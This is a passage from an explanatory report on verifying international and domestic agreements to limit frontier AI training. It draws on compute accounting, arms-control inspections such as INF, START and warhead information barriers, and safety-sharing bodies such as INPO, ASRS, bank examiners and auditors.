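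Replying to backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov points out that McCandlish was talking about most of the models, so the strongest ones may have used more compute. Nesov also argues that the threshold should depend on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If the largest Claude model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and better methods have since cut the compute needed to a third, matching it would still take 10²⁶. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has delayed to January, will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. That would occupy a million H100s for about three weeks, which an auditor would be much more likely to notice.

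Compute accounting is therefore better at confirming that nobody has started the next, larger run than at preventing anyone from repeating this year's results. It also becomes less useful over time for any fixed level of capability. Parshall estimates that training methods are currently improving about threefold a year. At that rate, a run that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 10²⁵ in two years. Another commenter on backslashN's post concludes that secret projects will be easier than planners had assumed, and that a pause therefore cannot last as long.

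An agreement could respond by lowering its threshold every year, but it would then have to monitor more organisations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets separate limits for training new models and for further training of existing ones, and monitoring would start at a lower level. It would also restrict the methods developers may use. According to Parshall, it exempts only groups of chips that are no more powerful than 16 H100s or that have limited memory. The treaty would therefore cover any organisation with three standard eight-chip servers, and most such organisations have nothing to do with frontier AI.

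Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can hold back a given capability indefinitely. They think verification should cover the newest and largest systems, so that society has time to prepare before others can build similar systems cheaply.

### How ready are the methods?

Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers. Each layer, if fully developed, could check all four conditions on its own, so a flaw in one layer would not ruin the whole scheme.

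| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | Limited versions exist | Researchers have repeatedly broken similar features |
| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Early pilots | Tapping every connection requires redesigned hardware |
| Sensors and recomputation | Inspectors measure power use and rerun samples | Laboratory tests | Measurements are imprecise |
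| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Available now | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Available now | Staff may lie |
| National intelligence | States spy on each other | In use | Others cannot easily check the evidence |

The verification layers that exist now depend on people, and nobody knows how often they would work against a determined government. Technical layers could be more reliable, but they are expensive. Monitoring individual chips might take millions of sensors. Existing chips may also be too insecure to keep their own records, since Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant security technology. If they are, replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

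*Verification for International AI Governance* gives a similar timeline. It rates rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. The main requirements are special monitoring hardware in every data centre and a neutral facility where both sides can run tests on secret material. The paper deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, including rapid improvement in AI methods and training runs that can spread across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Both of these now look realistic.

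Scher and Thiergart agree that most of the technology needs years of work, but they don't think governments have to wait for it. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, and more access can often make up for missing technology. For example, an inspector who may walk through a data centre and read its job records has less need for sophisticated sensors. But the inspector may also learn the developer's secrets, which is why companies and governments would prefer the sensors.

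Some of the delay comes from a lack of effort. Early in 2025, Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific technical problems were receiving little or no work. One of the larger sources of funding was $4.1 million in 2024 grants for devices that attach to AI chips and check what they do. A single large training run costs many times that amount. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that such a device could count a chip's operations inside a tamper-proof case and so help prove that the chip did not do certain work.

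### What rival companies need, and what rival countries need

Much of the most expensive equipment is meant for cases where the chip designer, the manufacturer, the cloud provider and the government might all help a developer cheat. American companies making an agreement with one another don't face that risk. They can usually trust Nvidia's sales records and the measurements built into its chips. Baker and colleagues note that anyone who trusts those measurements doesn't need external power sensors.

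A domestic agreement could begin with ordinary audits. Each developer would give an auditor a list of the chips it owns or rents, and the auditor would compare it with the records of chipmakers and cloud companies. The auditor would also need logs showing which jobs ran on which chips, the right to rerun a random sample of jobs, and access to the developer's accounts, since a large hidden run would generate bills. Staff would need legal protection for reporting violations.

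Google would be harder to audit than OpenAI or Anthropic because it designs its own chips and runs its own data centres. No independent supplier could confirm all of its declarations, so an auditor might need to inspect the buildings or install sensors. The agreement would also have to cover chips that companies rent abroad or through subsidiaries. But it would not need a search of the national grid, a neutral data centre or help from intelligence agencies.

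An agreement between the United States and China would need all of these. Each country would suspect the other of hiding functions in its chips and using its inspectors to steal secrets. They would have to jointly approve the design of every sensor and take apart a random sample of sensors to check for tampering. They would also have to track the chips that China makes for itself and secure the cooperation of other countries with large data centres. Whistleblowers would be less dependable, because a cheating government could threaten them. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between inspectors and staff, so that meeting an inspector would not mark anyone as an informer.

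Detecting a hidden run quickly enough may be the hardest requirement to meet. In the repeated game described earlier, patient developers had a reason to cheat if their rivals took more than ten months to find out, and impatient ones if it took more than three. Parshall's proposal is meant to find a hidden network within two years, because a secret run would not be worth continuing for much longer than that. By then, a country that had cheated could have finished its model and used it to build the next one. Inspectors would have to work several times as fast, or each country would have to believe that the penalty for cheating would still hurt after it had gained the lead.

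## How did arms inspectors check secrets without learning them?

As in DiGiovanni and Clifton's war example, a government may refuse to let inspectors look for banned missiles, even if it has none, because the inspectors may also see how to attack its bases. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency-security trade-off and argue that it is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

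Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting the other side look wherever it liked. In their model, state B may secretly try to build a weapon, and state A may respond by attacking or by arming itself. Weapons and wars are expensive, so both states would do better with an agreement. But it can only work if A is likely enough to catch cheating to deter B, and if A doesn't learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the agreement.

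These conditions can conflict, as in this hypothetical example. Suppose a secret attempt lowers B's payoff by 1 and succeeds 20% of the time, and success is worth 35 more to B than punishment. B then expects to gain 6 by trying. If A rewards B's compliance with 10 and withdraws the reward when it finds out about an attempt, A must find out at least 60% of the time to deter B. A always notices a finished weapon, so its monitoring has to catch at least half of the attempts that fail. If that takes visits to eight bases, but A could plan a successful attack after seeing six, no number of visits meets both conditions.

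A would need no visits if its own satellites and spies could catch half of the failed attempts. If the visits revealed only whether B was cheating, the model implies that an agreement would always be possible, however tempting the weapon.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The inspectors needed access to the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived, which were big enough to hide such a programme. They also needed to question the security office that guarded him, because it had concealed the weapons. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss this danger. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

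Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, since a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain feared they would also discover the "bareness of the cupboard", as the head of its navy described the country's depleted military stocks.

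AI developers face a similar conflict, because the records that would prove a pause are often stored with records of how the company trains its models. Exposure may do more lasting harm to a developer, because a rival that learns a training method can keep using it, while a government can move its guards or replenish its supplies after an inspection.

### What would count against this argument?

The argument would be hard to defend if states had often accepted inspections they believed were dangerous, or refused limits their own satellites could verify. Coe and Vaynman's cases fit their predictions, and the arms races in them account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. However, the researchers chose the cases, and they often have to judge how dangerous an inspection seemed from statements by officials who may have wanted an excuse to refuse it. In the 1980s, Soviet political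 leaders concluded that their own military had resisted inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. An AI company's staff could similarly call embarrassing information a trade secret.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) places the problem after detection, arguing that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect negotiations. If that is right, better monitoring achieves little, since B loses nothing when A catches it cheating. Domestic politics may matter too. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues, according to New Books Network, that uncertainty about a rival's leadership or internal stability can make agreements possible.

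### Counting missiles from outside the factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles travelled on mobile launchers, which satellites could miss, so the two countries needed inspections. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. It later decided against this because it would have let Soviet inspectors into its most sensitive factories.

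The negotiators instead looked for a few facts that would settle whether a missile was legal. One Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar railcars. But the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07, as the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains. Up to 30 American inspectors could live beside the factory and watch its exits day and night for as long as 13 years, but they could not go inside. They weighed and measured large railcars and used an imaging device to find the length and diameter of the missile inside. Eight times a year, they could also have a missile's canister opened. Soviet inspectors had similar rights outside a former rocket-motor plant in Utah.

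Opening eight canisters a year could deter large-scale cheating, but not an isolated violation. If the factory shipped 80 canisters a year and ten held banned missiles, eight random openings would find at least one about two-thirds of the time. If only one canister held a banned missile, the chance would be 10%. The negotiators could accept those odds because one extra missile would hardly have changed the military balance. AI developers might not, because one hidden training run could produce a model that matters more than all the declared ones.

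The treaty also allowed inspections at other sites at short notice. Each side could carry out up to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all, according to International Information Programs, then part of the US State Department. The two countries eliminated 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missile systems, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

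The inspections ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of developing a new banned missile, the 9M729. Russia said the missile's range was within the limit. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) proposed that Russia allow American experts to examine the features that determine range, such as the size of the fuel tank, while hiding everything else. Russia displayed the missile's canister in January 2019, but the United States objected that this could not show the missile's range, and left the treaty that August. Showing a rival a real object is of little use unless both sides have agreed which of its features to treat as evidence.

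The START treaties, which limited long-range weapons, relied on counting. The 1991 treaty allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year. New START, which came into force in 2011, allowed 18, though some of these combined two of the older inspections, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. In ten of the 18, inspectors could choose one missile and count its re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry its warheads. The host could cover them, but only individually, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Inspectors could therefore see how many there were but not what they looked like.

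Counting AI chips could work much the same way, since an inspector can count racks without reading any code. Monitoring exits is harder to adapt. Inspectors at Votkinsk could watch the railway because a banned missile had to leave by rail, and they could recognise it by its length. A model can leave a data centre through a cable and has no physical dimensions to measure.

Neither START treaty could force a country to keep its records open. After Russia failed to provide its data in March 2023, the United States withheld its own, and in June it stopped sending notifications about its missiles and launchers, according to the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). By 2024, American officials could say only that Russia "may have" slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. The treaty expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to observe its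 main limits for another year without verification, but the United States apparently had not replied by then, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Withholding data from a rival that has stopped sharing is a natural response, and one that DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional devices share, but it leaves both sides unable to check each other when they trust each other least. Companies in the same country could instead sign a contract that lets a court order disclosure.

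### A warhead behind a red or green light

Inspectors under these treaties did not verify that anyone had dismantled a warhead. To do so, they would have had to confirm that a sealed container held a real warhead without learning its design, because the design could help other countries build or improve their own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear states from helping non-nuclear states acquire nuclear weapons.

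An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a yes or a no. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe one they designed together. A detector records the gamma radiation from a container, and a small computer compares it with the radiation expected from the declared material. A green light means enough of the material is present, and a red light means it isn't. The device then deletes the measurements.

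The two countries tested the device in June 2009, in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. To avoid spreading real secrets, Norway played the nuclear state, Britain sent the inspectors, and radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The hosts took away the inspectors' phones and watches, gave them numbered notepads and read their notes before they left. The inspectors put glitter in the glue on their seals, so each had a random pattern the hosts could not easily copy. They then followed the mock bomb through several days of dismantlement. The device showed a green light all four times they used it.

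Some problems were mundane. Seals peeled off painted walls, and at times there were so few escorts that some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised. The more serious problem, which Norway and the United Kingdom call the initialisation problem, was that a green light confirmed that the material was present but not that the object was a bomb. The inspectors were confident they had followed the same object throughout but could not be sure what it had been at the start.

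Both sides also had to trust the device itself. Certification assures the host that the device leaks no secrets, and authentication assures the inspector that its light shows the correct result. Both are difficult because a modern chip has too many tiny parts for anyone to examine. By 2014 the device had measured plutonium in laboratories, but *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still described it as a research tool.

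Making a device simpler can make it easier to trust. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a device with no software, built from about 500 ordinary electronic parts, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. The sensitive signal passes through only 15 of them. The device fires neutrons at an object and counts those that pass through at two agreed ranges of energy. Enriched uranium absorbs many neutrons in one range and few in the other. The ratio of the two counts was 0.37 for enriched uranium and 0.48 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. A uranium foil in the beam, whose thickness only the host would know, keeps the inspector from working out the object's composition from the counts.

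Kowitt and colleagues tested the device on flat pieces of uranium, not on warheads or plutonium. They have not yet tested whether a fake with the wrong shape could fool it, or worked out how to certify every part of the equipment, including the detector and its cables. They also say that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of another's warheads under an arms control agreement.

A trusted execution environment does a similar job for an AI model by taking in secret weights and releasing only a score. But its processor has billions of transistors, which creates the problem that Kowitt and colleagues tried to avoid. A sensor that measures a data centre's power use might be simple enough for both sides to take apart, and it would reveal much less about the model.

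### Comparing warheads without measuring them

An information barrier still records the secret and then has to protect it. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording it in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Their method uses the logic of zero-knowledge proofs, with neutrons and detectors instead of calculations. It compares each object with a template, a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine.

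Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the idea with marbles in an earlier version, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice wants to prove that two bags hold equal numbers of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of a pair. Bob checks nine pairs. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles. If he finds 1,393 in both, he knows that the bags matched, but he can't tell how many of those marbles came from the bags.

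In the later design for warheads, neutrons pass through an object and leave bubbles in a set of detectors behind it. Suppose one detector would collect 1,000 bubbles with nothing in the way and 400 with a genuine warhead in the beam. Before the inspection, the host secretly puts 600 bubbles in that detector and adds to each of the others the number that would bring its total to 1,000. A genuine warhead then leaves every detector at about 1,000, the same count that a detector that started empty would show with no object in the way, so the inspector learns nothing about the warhead's design. A hollow fake that let through enough neutrons for 700 bubbles would bring the first detector to 1,300.

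A dishonest host could start that detector at 300 so that the fake reaches the agreed total. To prevent this, the host must prepare one set of detectors for the template and another for the test object, and the inspector decides at random whether to swap them. If the inspector swaps them, the fake's detector ends at 1,300 and the template's at 700. The host has a 50% chance of going undetected once, and about a 3% chance five times in a row. Cheating can also expose the host's secrets, because counts that differ from the agreed total reveal something about the objects.

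*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of this method on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes. A matching pattern gave flat counts, apart from random variation. The method easily detected three of four fakes. The fourth, in which one aluminium cube replaced a steel one, gave a result that a genuine object would produce by chance about 1.3% of the time. The researchers suggested a stricter test or more repetitions for differences that small.

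These methods fail if the template is a fake. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) proposes that inspectors arrive unannounced at a missile base and pick a weapon at random to serve as the template, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies. The inspectors would then have to watch that weapon until they used it. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) leaves the question of the first template open, because a full answer requires classified knowledge of how a country handles its warheads.

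AI developers can compare objects more easily, since a hash shows whether two files of weights are identical. But they have the same difficulty with the first template, because a published commitment shows that a model hasn't changed but doesn't show that it is the developer's best. An auditor could adapt the missile-base method by choosing, without warning, a server that the company's researchers are using and hashing the model on it.

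Inspectors can confirm that a warhead is gone by watching its dismantlement, but this method does not work for AI models. A developer that deletes a model in front of an auditor may have another copy on a different drive. Seals and cameras can track chips, but they cannot show that no other copy of the weights exists.

### How chemical companies learned to live with inspectors

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors visit ordinary factories, whose owners have trade secrets but no weapons. Chemical companies helped design the rules by advising the negotiators and opening working plants for trial inspections. The main American trade association also supported the treaty.

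Arms inspectors used managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that let the host protect unrelated secrets. When one country accuses another of a violation and demands an inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical tests to checking for substances on the treaty's lists. It can also ask the inspectors to pick a set number of buildings at random instead of searching them all. If the host refuses full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way.

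Before the pandemic, inspectors carried out roughly 240 routine inspections of chemical companies a year. But in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no country demanded an inspection on suspicion of cheating, so the strictest test of managed access never took place.

A later exercise by Norway and Britain, in December 2010, shows how managed access can fail. This time Britain hosted it at a real nuclear weapons site, and its team had instructions to put security first and only respond to requests. The inspectors received no plans of the building and could not learn how the container was made. Unclear descriptions and safety rules added to the confusion. The inspectors left without understanding how the building fitted into the dismantlement process or which routes someone might use to remove material. Norway and Britain concluded that hosts and inspectors should agree on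 procedures in advance, because a host that has to improvise will be extremely cautious.

AI companies could follow the chemical industry's example by running trial inspections before an agreement depends on them. Random access would also work in a data centre, where an auditor could choose 20 of 1,000 training jobs and examine only those. But few chemical companies wanted to make nerve gas, so the treaty's main burden on them was the inspections. An agreement to pace AI would limit what frontier developers most want to do, so they would have a stronger motive to use managed access to hide a violation.

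### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but provided no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining it. From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant laboratories and factories and accept visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would put its defence research and companies' confidential information at risk. American drug companies had also opposed routine visits. The protocol's supporters thought that managed access would protect legitimate secrets, but the negotiations collapsed.

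The trade-off is harsher in biology than in chemistry. A military stock of nerve gas takes tonnes of material and recognisable ingredients, while a tank that grows microbes for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a small sample is enough to start a new supply. An inspector may therefore need to look very closely. But a drug company may have spent years improving its microbe strain, and a competitor with a few of its living cells could grow its own. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the wider dilemma that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so states that want to limit a weapon may not want to give up the civilian benefits.

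Model weights are like the drug company's strain, since anyone who leaves with a copy has the product. Large training runs are more like chemical production, because they need big sites and specialised equipment that inspectors can count. If inspectors could verify an agreement by counting chips and checking the dates of training runs, developers would have less to fear from it than drug companies had from the biological protocol. But developers would object for much the same reason as the drug companies if inspectors had to examine weights or training methods.

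## How have competing firms in other industries shared safety information?

Nuclear power companies, airlines and banks also have commercial secrets, and some compete with each other, but they have shared safety information through confidential arrangements for decades. These arrangements have had some well-documented failures as well as successes.

### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects its members. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it ever since, and it now has 22 members. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory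 Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

A team visits each plant about every two years. A full review involves 18 to 25 people and alternates with a smaller visit. The team watches the operators handle simulated emergencies, examines maintenance and training, and rates the plant from 1 to 5. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) defines a 5 as a level at which the margin of safety is substantially reduced.

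INPO tells the company's chief executive the rating in a private meeting. Most members also belong to a shared insurer, which can read the reports, and the results affect what members pay for insurance. The public sees none of this. Members don't receive the details of one another's evaluations, but an engineer from one company may inspect another company's plant, because INPO borrows people from the industry for short assignments. It expected to borrow about 650 in 2025. Members also pool performance data. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO executive said that all stations had been reporting the same data for about three years and could compare themselves with the whole industry.

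Members agree not to pass INPO's reports to outsiders, use them for competitive advantage or bring them into lawsuits. INPO argues that plant staff would be less frank without these rules.

If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive takes it up with the company's chief executive and then with its board. INPO can also suspend a member, which would make it harder for the company to get insurance, but as of 2007 it had never needed to. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits INPO's success to the involvement of top executives and to harsh but private reviews, rather than to penalties or public embarrassment.

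However, the NRC also inspects plants itself. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 1991 that the NRC could read INPO's evaluations, but found no evidence that the NRC relied on them in place of its own inspections. A company that deceived INPO would therefore still have to deceive the NRC. If INPO discovers a violation that a company should have reported to the NRC, it also makes sure that the NRC hears about it.

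### Did INPO make nuclear plants safer?

American nuclear plants became safer and more reliable after 1979. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91%, and most had no such shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

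It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The accident also led to stricter federal regulation, and owners had a financial reason to improve, because a plant that shuts down less often sells more electricity. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), by the industry's trade association, NEI, credits INPO, the companies' own safety culture, and the NRC, including its focus on the largest risks. The INPO executive Gallier interviewed gave the companies most of the credit.

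INPO has also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity into the reactor's steel lid. The damage had built up over years while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant. INPO later called the event a defining moment for the industry and had every American plant study it.

Private grading may be more demanding than public grading. The NRC, which publishes its assessments, said that five of the country's 95 reactors needed additional inspection for 2025 (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*). INPO, which also oversees some foreign plants, had just under 70% of its stations in the category that needs the least attention, and was giving extra attention to the other 30% or so. The two bodies use different standards, but a private body can criticise a plant that obeys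 the law without alarming the plant's neighbours.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check INPO's claims about its own success. INPO wants to halve the number of "consequential events" by 2030. These events are possible precursors of more serious ones. In its chapter of the NRC's report, dated January 2025, INPO called this goal "challenging". A year later, an INPO executive said the industry had beaten the target every year. Both statements could be true, but the public would need INPO's data to find out.

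### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

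The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, funds the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report mistakes and hazards voluntarily. NASA has run it since 1976 because staff might not trust their employer or the regulator with reports of their own mistakes.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can avoid a fine or licence suspension, although the FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or cases that show incompetence, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years.

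Two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may phone the author for details. NASA then returns the part of the form with the author's name, deletes its own copy of that part, and eventually destroys the original report. The public database contains only versions without identifying details. NASA says nobody's identity has ever leaked.

The system relies mainly on giving people little reason to lie, and no inspector checks whether each report is true. People gain no money or publicity from inventing a report, and a pilot who broke no rule doesn't need the immunity that reporting offers. This would work less well for AI developers, who might exaggerate a danger to slow their rivals down.

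NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a hazard, or about one alert for every 280 reports. In 2023, for example, a report revealed that two FAA charts showed opposite directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a navigation beacon, so a pilot and a controller using different charts could have expected the same aircraft to turn different ways. The FAA told the controllers and arranged to correct the charts.

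The evidence that ASRS prevents accidents consists mostly of examples like this one. NASA itself calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

### Pooling flight data

Reports contain only what somebody noticed and chose to write down. Airlines also record data from their flights, but until 2008 no airline had a robust way to compare its safety record with the industry's (Rosenkrans, *Partners and Programs*, 2008).

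The FAA and the airlines created Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) in 2007. Seven airlines joined at first, and more than 220 operators now take part, according to ASIAS. The nonprofit research organisation MITRE runs the system as a trusted third party, and NBAA, a business aviation association, says it removes identifying details from the data. An airline can compare itself with an industry average but cannot look up a particular competitor.

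ASIAS members promise to use the data only for safety. In 2013, the FAA still did not let its inspectors use the confidential data to police airlines. This probably encouraged airlines to share more, but it left the agency with evidence it could not act on directly. ASIAS relies less on honest reporting than ASRS does, because much of its data comes from instruments. Since 2015, analysts have also been able to combine several records of the same flight, which should make a false record easier to notice.

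ASIAS has found hazards that no single airline could easily have seen. At Denver's airport, aircraft approaching two parallel runways were setting off collision warnings. ASIAS helped analyse the risk, and in 2022, after a decade of work on the problem, the FAA adopted a slightly angled approach to one runway, which keeps the aircraft further apart.

The rate of fatal airline accidents in the United States fell by 83% in the decade to 2007, but ASIAS could not have caused the decline because it started only at the end of that period.

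### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, says in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters there but did not analyse it well enough or act in time.

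According to NTSB (2026), pilots used one of the reporting programmes to file 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024, or about 18 a year. Radar data showed that helicopters on two routes came within 500 feet of airliners about 67 times a year. The counts cover slightly different periods and events, but they suggest that voluntary reports missed many encounters. NTSB (2026) also found that ASIAS had access to other measurements of how close aircraft came to each other, but did not actively monitor them.

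An FAA system also flagged 874 possible risks around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed them mainly to see whether rules had been broken and classified none as a near collision. The army did not take part in ASIAS, and the airline had no access to the radar data.

Helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had set off collision warnings in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. Removing names encourages people to report, but someone still has to tell the party that can fix the problem. If AI developers pooled reports of dangerous behaviour, whoever held the reports would need to be able to tell a developer privately that its own model was the cause, because an industry average would not show which model was responsible.

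### Bank examiners and Silicon Valley Bank

Federal examiners work on site year-round at the largest American banks. Amodei had them in mind when he proposed embedded evaluators. The law lets examiners see the bank's records and question its staff, and lying to them is a crime. A bank can show them its lawyers' advice without losing the right to withhold that advice from others in court. The regulator owns the resulting ratings and warnings, known as confidential supervisory information, and the bank generally may not publish them.

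Silicon Valley Bank failed despite access on these terms. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, and much of the money was in bonds that lost value when interest rates rose sharply in 2022. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, and California's banking regulator closed the bank the next morning.

The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, from its review of its own conduct, shows that examiners noticed weaknesses in 2020, 2021 and 2022 in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but issued no formal warning about them until November 2022. They also planned to lower the bank's rating, but the bank failed before they finished. When it failed, it had 31 unresolved warnings, three times the average for similar banks (Federal Reserve, 2023).

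Because the warnings were secret, depositors and investors couldn't press the bank to act on them, and nearly all the pressure had to come from the examiners. But publishing a warning can start a bank run, so banking has a stronger case for secrecy than most industries. The Federal Reserve released more than two dozen of its confidential documents about the bank only after it failed.

Observers disagree about what went wrong. The Federal Reserve's review blames examiners for being slow and too keen on consensus, and blames policies that lowered standards and encouraged a less assertive approach. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argues that examiners were quite assertive, but about compliance procedures and minor risks rather than the risks that caused the bank to fail. The two accounts are partly compatible, and neither mainly blames a lack of access.

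The Federal Reserve's recent changes are closer to the second account. In new guidelines, it tells examiners to focus on material financial risks and not to spend too much time on "processes, procedures, and documentation" (Fortune, 2025). It also plans to withdraw older warnings that don't fit this approach, according to Bloomberg's *Fed Moves to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws* (2026). The changes could help examiners notice the next serious risk, or they could leave them with fewer grounds to criticize a bank that is badly run but still profitable.

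One failure can't show how well bank examination works overall, because examinations are confidential and the public doesn't hear about the banks that fixed dangerous problems. But the case suggests that an evaluator inside an AI company needs a deadline for each serious problem and a way to escalate the problem if the company misses it. Rivals would gain little from an evaluator who found 31 problems but couldn't tell rivals about them or make the company fix them.

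### Auditors paid by the companies they check

Financial auditing already does much of what AI developers would want from an evaluator. An accounting firm examines a company's private records and publishes an opinion on whether its accounts are fair. Investors can then rely on the accounts without seeing the records. But the company pays the auditor, who may lose a valuable client by giving an unfavourable opinion.

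The energy company Enron became the best-known example of this conflict. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron was hiding debts in partnerships that it left out of its accounts, and Andersen approved those accounts. After Enron collapsed in 2001, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and most of its staff.

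The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a public board to inspect auditors, banned auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit, and required audit firms to replace the partner in charge of an audit every five years. Independent directors, rather than managers, must now choose the auditor, but the company still pays the auditor. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for some part of their opinion in about 46% of the audits it reviewed. The board picks riskier audits to inspect, so the overall rate is probably lower.

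*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested a larger change. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The true figure was 59%, so more than half of the favourable reports were false.

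The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. Under these rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

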